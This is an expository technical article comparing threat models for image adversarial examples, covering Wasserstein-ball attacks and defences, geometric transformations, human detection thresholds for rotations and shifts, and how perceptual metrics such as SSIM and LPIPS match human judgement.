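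That conclusion is reasonable if it means that a warped picture could pass for an ordinary photograph. But the participants never had to say whether the two pictures differed. They might also choose a photograph and a copy shifted by 20 pixels equally often, if both were neatly cropped, although anyone could see the difference. So the experiment does not show that people find the warped pictures similar to their originals, let alone indistinguishable from them. Even in realism there was a small difference, because the margin is about the size expected of a 95% interval with this many answers, and the interval does not reach 50%.

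Neither formula gives a distance between two images, because different warps can produce the same picture. For example, moving pixels around within a plain black background lengthens the arrows without changing the picture. The distance would be the size of the smallest warp that turns one image into the other.

### The cost of moving brightness

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, needs no warp. It treats an image as a heap of sand on each pixel, with more sand where the picture is brighter, and asks for the cheapest way to rearrange one image into the other. Moving a grain costs the amount of sand times the distance it travels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed a ball of this distance as a threat model in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. They first scale each image so that its pixel values sum to 1. The distance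 is then

$$d_W(x,y)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,C_{ij}\quad\text{where}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\ \ \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=y_j$$

Π_ij is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the straight-line distance between them in pixels.

Because the total brightness is 1, the Wasserstein distance can be read in pixels. If a picture moves by one pixel without losing anything at the edge, all of its brightness travels one pixel, so the distance is exactly 1. A 10-pixel shift gives a distance of 10. The Wasserstein distance therefore grows with the movement, whereas ℓ2 gives the thin white bar the same value for a shift of 1 or 10 pixels.

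Wong and colleagues introduce the distance as one that naturally covers rotation, translation and scaling. Their main result for CIFAR-10 is at a radius of 0.1, where their attack cut a standard network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. They note that this radius corresponds to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel. Shifting the whole image by one pixel needs a radius of 1, so a radius of 0.1 allows a shift of only a tenth of a pixel, compared with about 0.03 of a pixel for the half-black picture under the usual ℓ∞ limit. The attack makes many small local transfers of brightness, so it isn't a geometric attack in the ordinary sense. On MNIST they let the radius grow to 2, which is enough for a two-pixel shift.

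Raising the radius allows shifts, but it allows blurring sooner. Shifting the striped picture by one pixel moves every white column by one pixel, a distance of 1.0. Turning it into a blank grey card gives a distance of only 0.5, because each white column passes half its brightness to the black column beside it, so half the total moves one pixel. The shifted copy is therefore twice as far from the original as the grey card is, just as in ℓ2.

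This happens because the ball that Wong and colleagues use is convex, meaning that if it contains two images, it also contains every weighted average of them. They count convexity as an advantage, and it does make the ball much easier to search for a successful attack. But the grey card is the average of the stripes and their shifted copy, so any convex set that contains those two also contains the card. Likewise, a convex set that allows a photograph to shift left or right by 3 pixels also allows a double exposure of the two shifted copies. The set of rotations and shifts isn't convex, so it avoids this problem.

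#### Corrections to the attack

The distance takes a lot of computation because Π has 784², or 614,656, entries for a single MNIST digit. Wong and colleagues reduce this to 19,600 by letting brightness move only within a 5 × 5 square around each pixel, and they add a term to the problem that makes it fast to solve approximately. Their attack alternates between a step that increases the network's error and a projection that moves the image back into the ball. Two papers from 2020 found faults in the definition and the projection.

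*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) points out that scaling every image to the same total discards its overall brightness. Under this definition, dividing all pixel values by 30 leaves an image at distance zero from the original. Yet this change made a network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack misclassify 86% of MNIST digits. A person might do little better, since white pixels then have a value of only 8.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. The example is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in the distance than of a weakness in the network. Hu and colleagues fix the definition by requiring the original and altered images to have the same total brightness.

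The other fault is in how the attack handles pixel values outside the permitted range. Wong and colleagues clip them, which is harmless for an ℓp ball. But clipping removes brightness, and Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) note in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that the Wasserstein distance between images with different total brightness is undefined. Hu and colleagues found that clipping could also push images out of the ball. With their stronger attack, clipped images exceeded the radius by 50% on average.

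The approximate projection made attacks weaker. Wu and colleagues tested it on a point at distance 0.797 from the centre of a ball of radius 0.5. A correct projection would put the point on the boundary, at distance 0.5, but the approximate one put it between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the settings. They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network using an exact method with a radius of 0.005, which allows a shift of one two-hundredth of a pixel. This reduced the network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% under the earlier attack at the same radius.

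Wu and colleagues also dispute that these attacks follow the content of the picture. Wong and colleagues had observed that their attack's changes traced the shapes in the image, and took this as a sign of a more natural threat model. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect by increasing the extra term that speeds up the calculation. With little or none of that term, the changes affected only a few pixels, so the shapes came from the approximation and not from the Wasserstein distance itself.

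#### Defences against Wasserstein attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Wong and colleagues used it to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under their attack from 3% to 76% at a radius of 0.1. The defence was much less effective against the stronger attacks. On MNIST, at a radius of about 0.26, Wong and colleagues' defended network kept 91% accuracy under their own attack but 8% under Hu and colleagues' attack.

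Hu and colleagues trained a better defended network and tested whether it also withstood ordinary rotations, shifts and blurs. It should have withstood them if the Wasserstein ball were a good stand-in for geometric attacks. The table gives accuracy on transformations of fixed size that were not chosen to fool the network.

| Test images | Standard network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 98.9% | 92.8% |
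| MNIST, shift of 10% of the width | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| MNIST, shift of 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| MNIST, rotation of 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shift of 20% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation of 10° | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation of 20° | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur 5 pixels wide | 17.8% | 35.1% |

The defended network usually did worse than the standard one. It did better on the larger CIFAR-10 rotation and marginally better on the larger MNIST shift, but Hu and colleagues count only the blurred CIFAR-10 pictures as a success. They suggest that the defence covers too small a radius. That can't be the whole explanation, because they measured the same distance, 1.6, for the 5-pixel blur and the 10° rotation on CIFAR-10, yet the defence doubled accuracy on the blur and lowered it on the rotation. Part of the reason may be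 that the standard network left far more room for improvement on blurs, but the result also fits the example of the stripes, where blurring is the efficient way to use the allowed distance.

Hu and colleagues propose also limiting the variance of the movements in the transport plan, to make the ball more like a set of natural movements. This variance is zero when all the brightness moves the same distance in the same direction, as in a shift. They did not test the idea, and they note that the restriction isn't convex, so the existing methods could not easily handle it. The 5 × 5 squares are another obstacle because they rule out any shift of more than 2 pixels.

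Wasserstein balls cause a different problem for proofs of robustness. Many proof methods take an interval of possible values for each pixel and track those intervals through the network. But even a small Wasserstein ball may let an attacker move all of any one pixel's intensity into its neighbours, or fill that pixel from them. Wong and colleagues conclude that each pixel's interval then covers its whole range, so the method can't prove anything useful.

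### One shift and one rotation

For MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues limit shifts to 3 pixels and rotations to 30°. Comparing these two limits on a 28 × 28 image shows how much the results vary among these distances.

A rotation by θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). The centre of a corner pixel is 19.1 pixels from the centre of the image, so a rotation of 30° moves it by 2 × 19.1 × 0.259, or 9.9 pixels. The displacements of two adjacent pixels differ by 2 sin(15°), or 0.52 of a pixel, everywhere in the image. A shift of 3 pixels gives every pixel the same displacement.

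The geodesic distance for a given shift or rotation depends on the image. For a white bar 1 pixel wide that runs down the middle of the image, the distance is 4.2 for a sideways shift of 3 pixels and about 6.0 for the rotation, both measured along the direct path. For a perfect disc in the centre, the shift has the larger distance because rotating the disc changes nothing.

For the Wasserstein distance, the shift costs 3.0 if the digit stays inside the frame. Hu and colleagues measured an average of 1.5 for MNIST digits turned by 20° and found that cost rises roughly in line with the angle, which suggests about 2.2 for 30°. (Their value for a shift of 2.8 pixels is also 2.2, lower than the exact cost without cropping, perhaps because they rounded to whole pixels.)

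| Distance | 3-pixel shift | 30° rotation | Rotation that equals the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter metric | 1 | 1 | 30° |
| Geodesic distance, white bar | 4.2 | 6.0 | 21° |
| Longest arrow, in pixels | 3 | 9.9 | 9° |
| Difference between neighbouring arrows | 0 | 0.52 | 0° |
| Wasserstein distance, MNIST digit | 3.0 | about 2.2 | about 40° |

The 30° rotation and the 3-pixel shift are equal under the parameter metric only because those values are its limits. The rotation is more than three times as large as the shift when measured by the farthest any pixel moves, but the shift is larger in Wasserstein distance.

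The disagreement matters to anyone who wants a single bound ε to cover both movements. With the longest arrow, ε would have to be 9.9 pixels, which also permits shifting the image by more than a third of its width, enough to cut off part of most digits. With the Wasserstein distance, ε would have to be 3.0. That is nearly twice the distance Hu and colleagues measured for a 7-pixel blur, which already reduced a standard MNIST network's accuracy to 62%.

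## What people notice and what they still recognise

The distances compared so far equate a 3-pixel shift with rotations of different sizes, and only experiments on people can show which distance comes closest to human judgement. Some experiments measure the smallest change that observers detect, which helps determine whether two pictures are indistinguishable. Others measure how large a visible difference looks, or whether people still give the altered picture the same name.

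### The smallest turn or shift that people detect

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured how far an ImageNet photograph can turn, shift or grow before people notice. They used a method called forced choice. The observer sees an original and an altered copy and must pick the altered one, even if the two look identical. Someone who sees no difference has to guess and is right half the time. As the change gets larger, the share of correct answers rises from 50% towards 100%, along an S-shaped curve:

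$$p(\theta)=\frac12+\frac{1}{2\left(1+e^{-k(\theta-\theta_\tau)}\right)}$$

Here θ is the size of the change, k sets the steepness of the curve, and θ_τ is the detection threshold. When θ equals θ_τ, the exponential is 1 and p is 0.75. An observer who saw the change on half the trials and guessed on the others would also score 75%. People therefore see a change at the threshold about half the time, and they occasionally see some smaller changes too.

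The table compares the results with older values that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues collected. These values come from simple synthetic patterns made for the laboratory and from Gabor patches, which are small striped patterns that fade at the edges.

| Change | Photographs | Older synthetic stimuli | Gabor patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3.6° ± 1.5° | 3° | 2.7° |
| Shift, in degrees of visual angle | 0.23° ± 0.10° | 0.024° | 0.12° |
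| Enlargement | × 1.03 ± 0.02 | × 1.03 | – |

Visual angle, measured in degrees, is how much of an observer's view something takes up, so it depends on the viewing distance. A little finger at arm's length covers roughly one degree.

The thresholds for rotation and scale hardly depend on the stimulus, but the threshold for shifts is almost ten times higher with photographs than in the older experiment. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute this to hyperacuity, the ability to judge position very finely under favourable conditions, such as noticing that two thin lines don't quite line up. Only the older experiment came close to such conditions. The threshold for shifts therefore depends on the viewing conditions. Someone who flicks between two versions of a photograph at the same place on a screen would probably notice a shift much smaller than 0.23°.

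The task may also make the thresholds for photographs somewhat too high, because picking out the altered picture is harder than saying whether two pictures differ. An observer shown two views of a pebble might see that one is turned relative to the other but not know which is the original.

Even so, the measurements are precise enough to judge some claims about small rotations. Jordan and colleagues described rotations that people cannot perceive but allowed up to 7.5°. That is twice the detection threshold and well above 5.1°, the top of the uncertainty range, so most people who compared the two pictures would notice. The usual norm ball is too strict by a much larger factor. The half-black picture reaches the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 at a rotation of 0.12°, a thirtieth of the detection threshold.

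*Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) presents a similarity score that learns from altered pictures. The paper puts a just-noticeable rotation at 2.3° to 3.2° and a just-noticeable enlargement at 2% to 3%. It takes these levels from existing work on human thresholds, so they don't independently confirm that work.

### How the difference grows

In *RAID-Database*, Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024) measured how different a picture looks once the change is large enough to be obvious, which a threshold doesn't show. (Their RAID is unrelated to the set of attacked pictures of the same name.) They altered each of 24 photographs in four ways at nine levels, producing 864 images. The alterations were added noise, rotation by up to 18° in steps of 2°, sideways shifts of up to 0.63° of visual angle, and changes in scale of up to 9%. All the photographs appeared as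 discs with soft edges so that observers could not use the frame as a guide.

On each trial an observer saw four versions of one photograph, arranged as two pairs, and chose the pair with the larger difference. The method, called maximum likelihood difference scaling, gives every version a position ψ on a scale of perceived difference. It assumes that the observer compares the two gaps with some random error:

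$$\Delta=|\psi_4-\psi_3|-|\psi_2-\psi_1|+\text{noise}$$

If Δ is positive, the observer chooses the pair made up of versions 3 and 4. A computer then finds the positions that make the observers' actual choices most probable. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation of the noise.

For one of the photographs, the original is at 0, the 6° turn at 1.42, the 12° turn at 3.23 and the 18° turn at 4.92. The gap between 0° and 6° is 1.42, and the gap between 12° and 18° is 1.69. Under the model, observers comparing these two pairs should judge the 12° and 18° pair to be more different about 61% of the time, which is not far from chance. So another 6° looks like roughly the same change whether the picture starts out level or already tilted.

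Daudén-Oliver and colleagues found this pattern for all the geometric changes. Perceived difference grew nearly linearly with the angle, the shift or the scale factor, while the curves for noise flattened out. Their preprint reports more than 20,000 comparisons by 105 observers, and the enlarged *RAID-Dataset* has over 40,000 comparisons by 210 observers. The detection thresholds estimated from the low end of the curves agreed with earlier ones. Montoliu, Laparra and colleagues (2026) use the same data to study detection in terms of mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by the number of pixel values.

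The straight lines support the parameter metric, at least within one photograph and one kind of movement, because they mean that twice the angle looks about twice as different. But the slope varies between photographs. A rotation was much more visible in pictures with a marked horizon than in pictures without horizontal features. This supports Kanbak and colleagues' second complaint about such metrics.

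The perceived difference also shows no jump up to 18° that a limit could be set just below. Differences between 18° and 30° have to be extrapolated. Extending the line for the photograph above would give a perceived difference of about 8.2 at 30°, but the line can't stay straight indefinitely, because a 360° turn restores the original.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) uses RAID's curves for shifts to check whether image-recognition networks respond as people do. Instead of measuring each shifted copy's distance from the original, it adds up the distances from each copy to the next, which is the idea behind the geodesic distance. It reports curves that closely resemble the human ones. This is weak evidence about the networks, because equal shifts tend to produce steps of similar length, so the total grows almost linearly with the shift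 for almost any network.

### Names for pictures inside a norm ball

People may disagree about how similar two pictures are because they have different kinds of similarity in mind. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by asking people what each picture showed. If one group names the original correctly and another group gives the altered copy a different name, the pictures are not similar. If the groups agree, the pictures are probably similar, though they may still look different.

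The participants were 399 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. Each person labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten categories, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures with a change meant to fool only a neural network, and a third saw pictures with a change meant to mislead people as well. The two sets of altered pictures were about equally far from the originals.

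| Pictures and size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to fool a network | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels changed on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the average shares of correct labels. For MNIST, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible, about 35 of the 784 on average. People nearly always mislabelled the edited digits, yet their average confidence was 4.19. For CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues used an algorithm and SSIM, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. They kept the pixel distance the same and aimed for a high SSIM to keep a picture recognisable, or a low SSIM to make it hard to recognise.

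The MNIST result is hard to dispute, since a few well-placed pixels can turn one digit into another. The CIFAR-10 results depend more on the limits chosen. A change of 0.1 is 25.5 brightness levels, over three times the now usual limit of 8. The ℓ2 limit of 6 is also loose, because changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a distance of only 1.7. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by trial because they found no accepted limit in earlier work, and they acknowledge that a smaller one might not allow an attacker to mislead people. So the experiment doesn't show that people misname pictures within the standard CIFAR-10 limit.

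An ℓ2 ball cannot be made large enough for rotations without also including images that people misname. Sharif and colleagues measured two pictures, a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and translated, and found ℓ2 distances of at least 15.8 from the originals. A ball that includes the rotated dog is more than twice the size of one in which people already gave wrong names 43% of the time. Sharif and colleagues did not show rotated pictures to their participants, so the claim that people would still see a dog needs other evidence.

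### Naming turned objects

In *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing*, Harris, Dux and colleagues (2008) asked fifteen students to name photographs of objects that have a clear upright position, rotated by 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. The students saw each object once, without practice, and answered as quickly as they could. Accuracy was between 84% and 92% at every angle, and the angle had no reliable effect on it. Response time rose steadily by 0.67 milliseconds per degree, so a 30° turn added about 20 milliseconds and turning an object upside down added about 120. With 240 answers per angle, the experiment could have missed a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points, but not a very large one.

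Other experiments found similar results. In *Components of action representations evoked when identifying manipulable objects*, people named upright objects in 1,139 milliseconds and rotated ones in 1,168, with errors on only 1.5% of trials. In *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones*, participants saw each picture for only about a tenth of a second, but their accuracy was 86% for upright objects and 83% for objects rotated within the picture, a difference too small to be reliable.

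The slowdown has been known since at least 1985, when Jolicoeur found that recognition time rises linearly with angle (*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, 2022). One explanation is that people mentally turn the object upright before recognising it. *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of 'Stopped Processing'* counters that people can't know which way to turn an object until they have recognised it. The delay might instead come after recognition, for instance from double-checking the orientation. A further experiment by Harris and colleagues, with 102 students, fits this view. Seeing a turned object flashed for 70 milliseconds or longer helped people name the same object upright, and it helped equally at all angles. On either explanation, people who have time to look give a turned object the same name as an upright one.

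#### Unusual poses and short glimpses

Time matters more when an object turns in depth, so that the viewer sees its underside or one end. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made pictures from computer models of 51 kinds of object. They asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50% on average.

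| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With unlimited time, people did as well on unusual poses as on upright ones. Most of the networks and vision-language models did worse on the unusual ones, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was already a clear exception in 2024. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, since Ollikka and colleagues chose about half of the unusual poses because they had fooled another network. On the remaining poses, people were still nearly perfect, while the best of the five networks scored 82%.

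We can't infer much from these figures about a tilt of 30°, because turning in depth hides parts of an object and Ollikka and colleagues don't break the results down by angle. They mention a jellyfish and a parachute that were hard to recognise in a short glimpse, although both had only been turned within the picture. If the attacked system has a human supervisor who only glances at a screen, a test with unlimited viewing time would overestimate what the supervisor can recognise.

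#### Letters and shapes

For letters, the closest evidence comes from asking people to match characters rather than name them. Qiu and colleagues showed nine people 60 pairs of characters from five scripts and asked whether rotating one image could produce the other. The rotations ranged from 10° to 90°. Everyone answered every pair correctly, in under 3 seconds on average, even for scripts such as Armenian and Malayalam. Two models from 2025 were tested on larger sets of the same kind. GPT-5.2 was right 74% of the time for printed English letters and 68% for handwritten ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% and 68%. The models most often erred by answering that a rotated letter was a different letter.

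In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), people and models also judged rotated shapes. Human accuracy fell modestly as the angle grew, while the models' accuracy fell sharply beyond 75°. In *Mirror-normal difference in the late phase of mental rotation*, people decided whether a character was normal or mirrored. They took 816 milliseconds when a normal character was upright, 891 at 60° and 1,506 at 180°, though the difference between upright and 60° was not reliable. Mirrored characters took longer throughout.

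### The 30° limit against the human data

The 30° limit that Engstrom and colleagues use is 8.3 times the detection threshold for rotation, or between 6 and 14 times given the uncertainty in the threshold. Nobody can defend the limit by claiming that the rotated pictures are indistinguishable from the originals.

Whether a tilted picture still counts as *alike* is debatable. RAID shows that a tilt looks steadily more different as it grows, but it tested tilts only up to 18° and did not measure whether people still considered the pictures similar. People are also poor at judging how far something has been rotated. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), they picked the exact angle of a rotated object 56.5% of the time, and typically confused neighbouring angles such as 30° and 45°. Someone who accepts a 30° tilt as similar would therefore probably accept a somewhat larger one, and these measurements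 give no reason to choose 30° over 25° or 40°.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that a transformed image keeps the same label. Harris and colleagues found no loss of accuracy at 30° or any larger angle, so the 30° limit is conservative for ordinary objects.

The limit on shifts is closer to the threshold. In the RAID experiments, a photograph took up 7.1° of visual angle, so the threshold of 0.23° is 3.2% of the picture's width, or almost exactly one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture. People would therefore notice a one-pixel shift only about half the time, even though it moves the half-black picture to the greatest possible ℓ∞ distance. The limit of roughly 10% of the width is about three times the threshold.

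These thresholds give a rough estimate of which rotation matches a 3-pixel shift for humans. On an MNIST digit shown at the same size, a 3-pixel shift is 3.3 times the threshold for shifts, and a 12° rotation is 3.3 times the threshold for rotations. Among the distances compared earlier, the longest arrow comes closest, with 9°. The parameter metric gives 30° and the Wasserstein distance about 40°. If both thresholds are off by their full uncertainty in opposite directions, the matching rotation could be anywhere from 5° to 30°, a range that also includes the 21° from the geodesic distance for the white bar. The thresholds were measured on photographs rather than digits, which adds further uncertainty.

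How noticeable a shift is compared with a rotation depends on the size of the picture on the screen. If the digit appears a third as large, a 3-pixel shift covers a third of the visual angle and falls close to the threshold for noticing it, while a 30° rotation remains 30°, so no fixed conversion between pixels and degrees can be right for every viewer.

### Where a turn changes the name

The labels of some pictures depend on their orientation. If rotating a picture by α changes it from one category to another, a picture rotated by more than half of α is closer to the other category than to its own. A limit of 30° in either direction is therefore safe only if the categories are more than 60° apart. The angles below follow from the shapes themselves.

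| Categories | Turn from one to the other | Halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9, M and W, u and n | 180° | 90° |
| N and Z | 90° | 45° |
| Road-sign arrows for "ahead only" and "turn left" | 90° | 45° |
| Road-sign arrows for "turn left" and "keep left" | 45° | 22.5° |
| Plus sign and multiplication sign | 45° | 22.5° |

A 6 rotated by 30° is still far from being a 9, so the usual 30° limit does no harm on MNIST. It would fail for British road signs, where an arrow pointing straight left means "turn left" and one pointing diagonally down to the left means "keep left". If the "keep left" sign is rotated 30° clockwise, its arrow is 15° from "turn left" and 30° from its original direction, so a classifier that changes its answer has arguably made no mistake. Similarly, a plus sign rotated by 30° in either direction is closer to a multiplication sign than to an upright plus.

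The shapes are equally close at the halfway point, but people may switch names earlier or later. Surroundings such as a leaning post or the black corners of the frame can also show viewers that the whole picture has turned, and they may then correct for it, but a sign cut out as a plain disc lacks these clues.

A rotated face still belongs to the same person, but people recognise upside-down faces much less reliably than upright ones, so the human judgement that defines "same label" becomes unreliable at large angles. By contrast, cells under a microscope and fields seen from the air have no upright position, and their labels stay the same at every angle.

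## Image similarity metrics tested against human thresholds

Human detection thresholds can be used to test perceptual metrics. People can only just detect a 3.6° rotation, so a metric that matches human vision should give it the same score as other barely detectable changes, such as faint noise. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested six metrics this way, and none passed for every kind of movement.

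### How the metrics compare two pictures

SSIM, short for "structural similarity", compares two pictures x and y through small windows. In each window it takes the average brightness μ and the variance σ² of each picture. It also takes their covariance σ_xy, which is high when both pictures are bright in the same places. The score for the window is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

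where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

The covariance in SSIM depends on position. If the one-pixel black and white stripes shift by one pixel, the averages and variances stay the same, but each picture is now bright where the other is dark. The covariance is then −σ², and the SSIM score is close to −1, the lowest possible. A blank grey card has zero covariance with any picture and scores about 0 against the stripes. SSIM therefore scores the stripes as more similar to the grey card than to their shifted copy, as the ℓ2 norm does.

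LPIPS compares the internal signals of a neural network instead of pixels. Both pictures pass through a network that has learned to classify photographs. Each layer of the network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each place. LPIPS scales the features at each position to a common length, subtracts one picture's features from the other's, and adds up the squared differences:

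$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\sum_c w_{lc}\,\big(F^l_{hwc}(x)-F^l_{hwc}(y)\big)^2$$

F is the scaled feature c of layer l at row h and column w, and H and W are the map's height and width. The weights w_lc come from fitting the score to human judgements.

The subtraction again pairs values at the same position. Suppose one row of a feature map is 0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0. If the picture shifts so that the pattern moves one place, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 1, 0. The squared differences total 25 + 16 + 1 = 42. If the pattern had vanished from the picture instead, they would total only 26.

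DISTS uses the same kind of network but compares each pair of feature maps in two ways. It compares their averages, which ignores position, and it computes a position-sensitive covariance like the one in SSIM.

*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) trains PIM without human labels, using pairs of video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart from 40,000 online videos. Training rewards the network for keeping information the two frames share and discarding the rest. The network outputs a probability distribution for each position at several scales, and the score measures how far apart the two pictures' distributions are. In the simplest version, this is the squared distance between their averages. PIM still compares matching positions, but because things move slightly from one frame to the next, training discourages features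 that change with every small movement.

### From a score to an angle

LPIPS and SSIM scores aren't measured in degrees, and a score of 0.1 on one isn't comparable to 0.1 on the other. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues converted the scores to angles in four steps.

1. They rotated 250 pictures from each of four image sets by up to 10° in either direction, in steps of 0.1°, and averaged the metric's distance d between originals and copies at each angle.
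2. They put every metric on a common scale using TID2013, a database of distorted photographs with human ratings. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve 𝒟 = a·d^b for each metric, so that 𝒟 predicts the rating from the distance.
3. They found the human threshold on this scale. Five observers made 1,500 forced choices between originals and distorted copies, and were right 75% of the time at a rating of 0.44 ± 0.05.
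4. They solved a·d^b = 0.44 for d, and read off the angle at which the metric's average distance reaches that value.

The distance at the threshold is 0.017 for LPIPS and 0.020 for RMSE, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.020 is about 5 brightness levels out of 255. The same procedure gives thresholds for shifts and enlargements. PerceptNet, the sixth metric, is a network modelled on the early stages of human vision.

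| Metric | Rotation, MNIST | Rotation, CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ImageNet | Shift, ImageNet | Enlargement, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 2° ± 1° | 1.1° ± 0.6° | 0.19° ± 0.09° | 0.036° ± 0.010° | × 1.008 |
| SSIM | 2.9° ± 1.5° | 1.5° ± 0.7° | 0.15° ± 0.06° | 0.033° ± 0.004° | × 1.007 |
| LPIPS | 3.7° ± 2° | 1.4° ± 1.2° | 0.15° ± 0.11° | 0.05° ± 0.04° | × 1.009 |
| DISTS | 1.2° ± 0.8° | 0.7° ± 0.4° | 0.11° ± 0.05° | 0.13° ± 0.15° | × 1.008 |
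| PerceptNet | 4.0° ± 1.7° | 3.6° ± 1.8° | 0.22° ± 0.09° | 0.036° ± 0.010° | × 1.008 |
| PIM | 10.7° ± 8.1° | 1.7° ± 0.9° | 0.2° ± 0.5° | 0.15° ± 0.13° | × 1.009 |
| People | – | – | 3.6° ± 1.5° | 0.23° ± 0.10° | × 1.03 |

On ImageNet, the metrics reach the human threshold at rotations of 0.11° to 0.22°, so they are 16 to 33 times as sensitive as people. DISTS and PIM come closest to people on shifts, which are measured in degrees of visual angle, and their ranges include the human value. All six metrics are too sensitive to enlargement on ImageNet but not sensitive enough on MNIST, where a digit has to grow by 9% to 30% before the metrics reach the threshold.

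Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which they checked only whether a metric ranks the transformations in the same order as people do. For each transformation, they measured how much the pixels have to change before people notice. People notice rotations, shifts and enlargements at smaller pixel changes than they notice a change in the colour of the light. No metric reproduced the full human order on any of the four image sets, though PerceptNet came close.

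#### Degrees and pixels

The results look much better on MNIST. LPIPS, SSIM and PerceptNet are close to the human threshold, and RMSE's margin of error includes 3°, the older threshold for synthetic patterns. But RMSE, which only compares pixels, misses the human threshold by a factor of 19 on photographs, so it seems unlikely that it matches human vision on digits.

The size of the pictures probably explains this. TID2013 photographs are 512 pixels wide, and RMSE reaches the threshold on them at 0.10°, which moves the left and right edges by 256 × sin(0.10°), or 0.45 of a pixel. On CIFAR-10, the edges are 16 pixels from the centre, and RMSE reaches the threshold at 1.1°, which moves them by 0.31 of a pixel. An MNIST digit reaches about 10 pixels from the centre, so 2° moves its outer parts by 0.35 of a pixel. RMSE therefore crosses the threshold when the content has moved by a third to a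 half of a pixel, whatever the angle. People judge by the angle, and a 3.6° rotation moves the edges of a CIFAR-10 picture by 1 pixel and those of a TID2013 photograph by 16.

So the agreement on MNIST is mostly due to the pictures being small. Shrinking photographs to 32 pixels before comparing them could produce a similar agreement, but the metric would then miss fine noise and blur. Picture size also affects how well a metric matches ordinary quality ratings. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, report that the correlation between DISTS and the human ratings in TID2013 falls from 0.815 to 0.717 when the pictures are twice as large.

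#### How far to trust the angles

The common scale is the weakest part of the method because a single curve has to summarize all of TID2013's distortions, which include noise, blur and compression. Saini and colleagues show five distortions of one photograph with nearly the same pixel error but very different ratings, so an RMSE of 0.020 may be invisible for one distortion and obvious for another. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026), which proposes a score for geometric and colour changes, avoids TID2013 as outdated and too narrow. The threshold of 0.44 is also based on only five observers.

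Still, one purpose of the test is to fit the scale to other distortions. A threat model with a single bound ε for both noise and rotation needs a distance that is equal for equally visible noise and rotation.

Image preparation also affects the measured distances. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues surrounded each colour photograph with mirrored copies of itself before rotating it, to avoid black corners. The attacks of Engstrom and colleagues usually leave the corners black, which would add to every metric's distance. Interpolation, on the other hand, may have increased the measured distances by slightly blurring the images. The blur is strongest when content lands halfway between pixels, and content has moved about that far when RMSE reaches the threshold. A sharper resampling method would reduce the blur.

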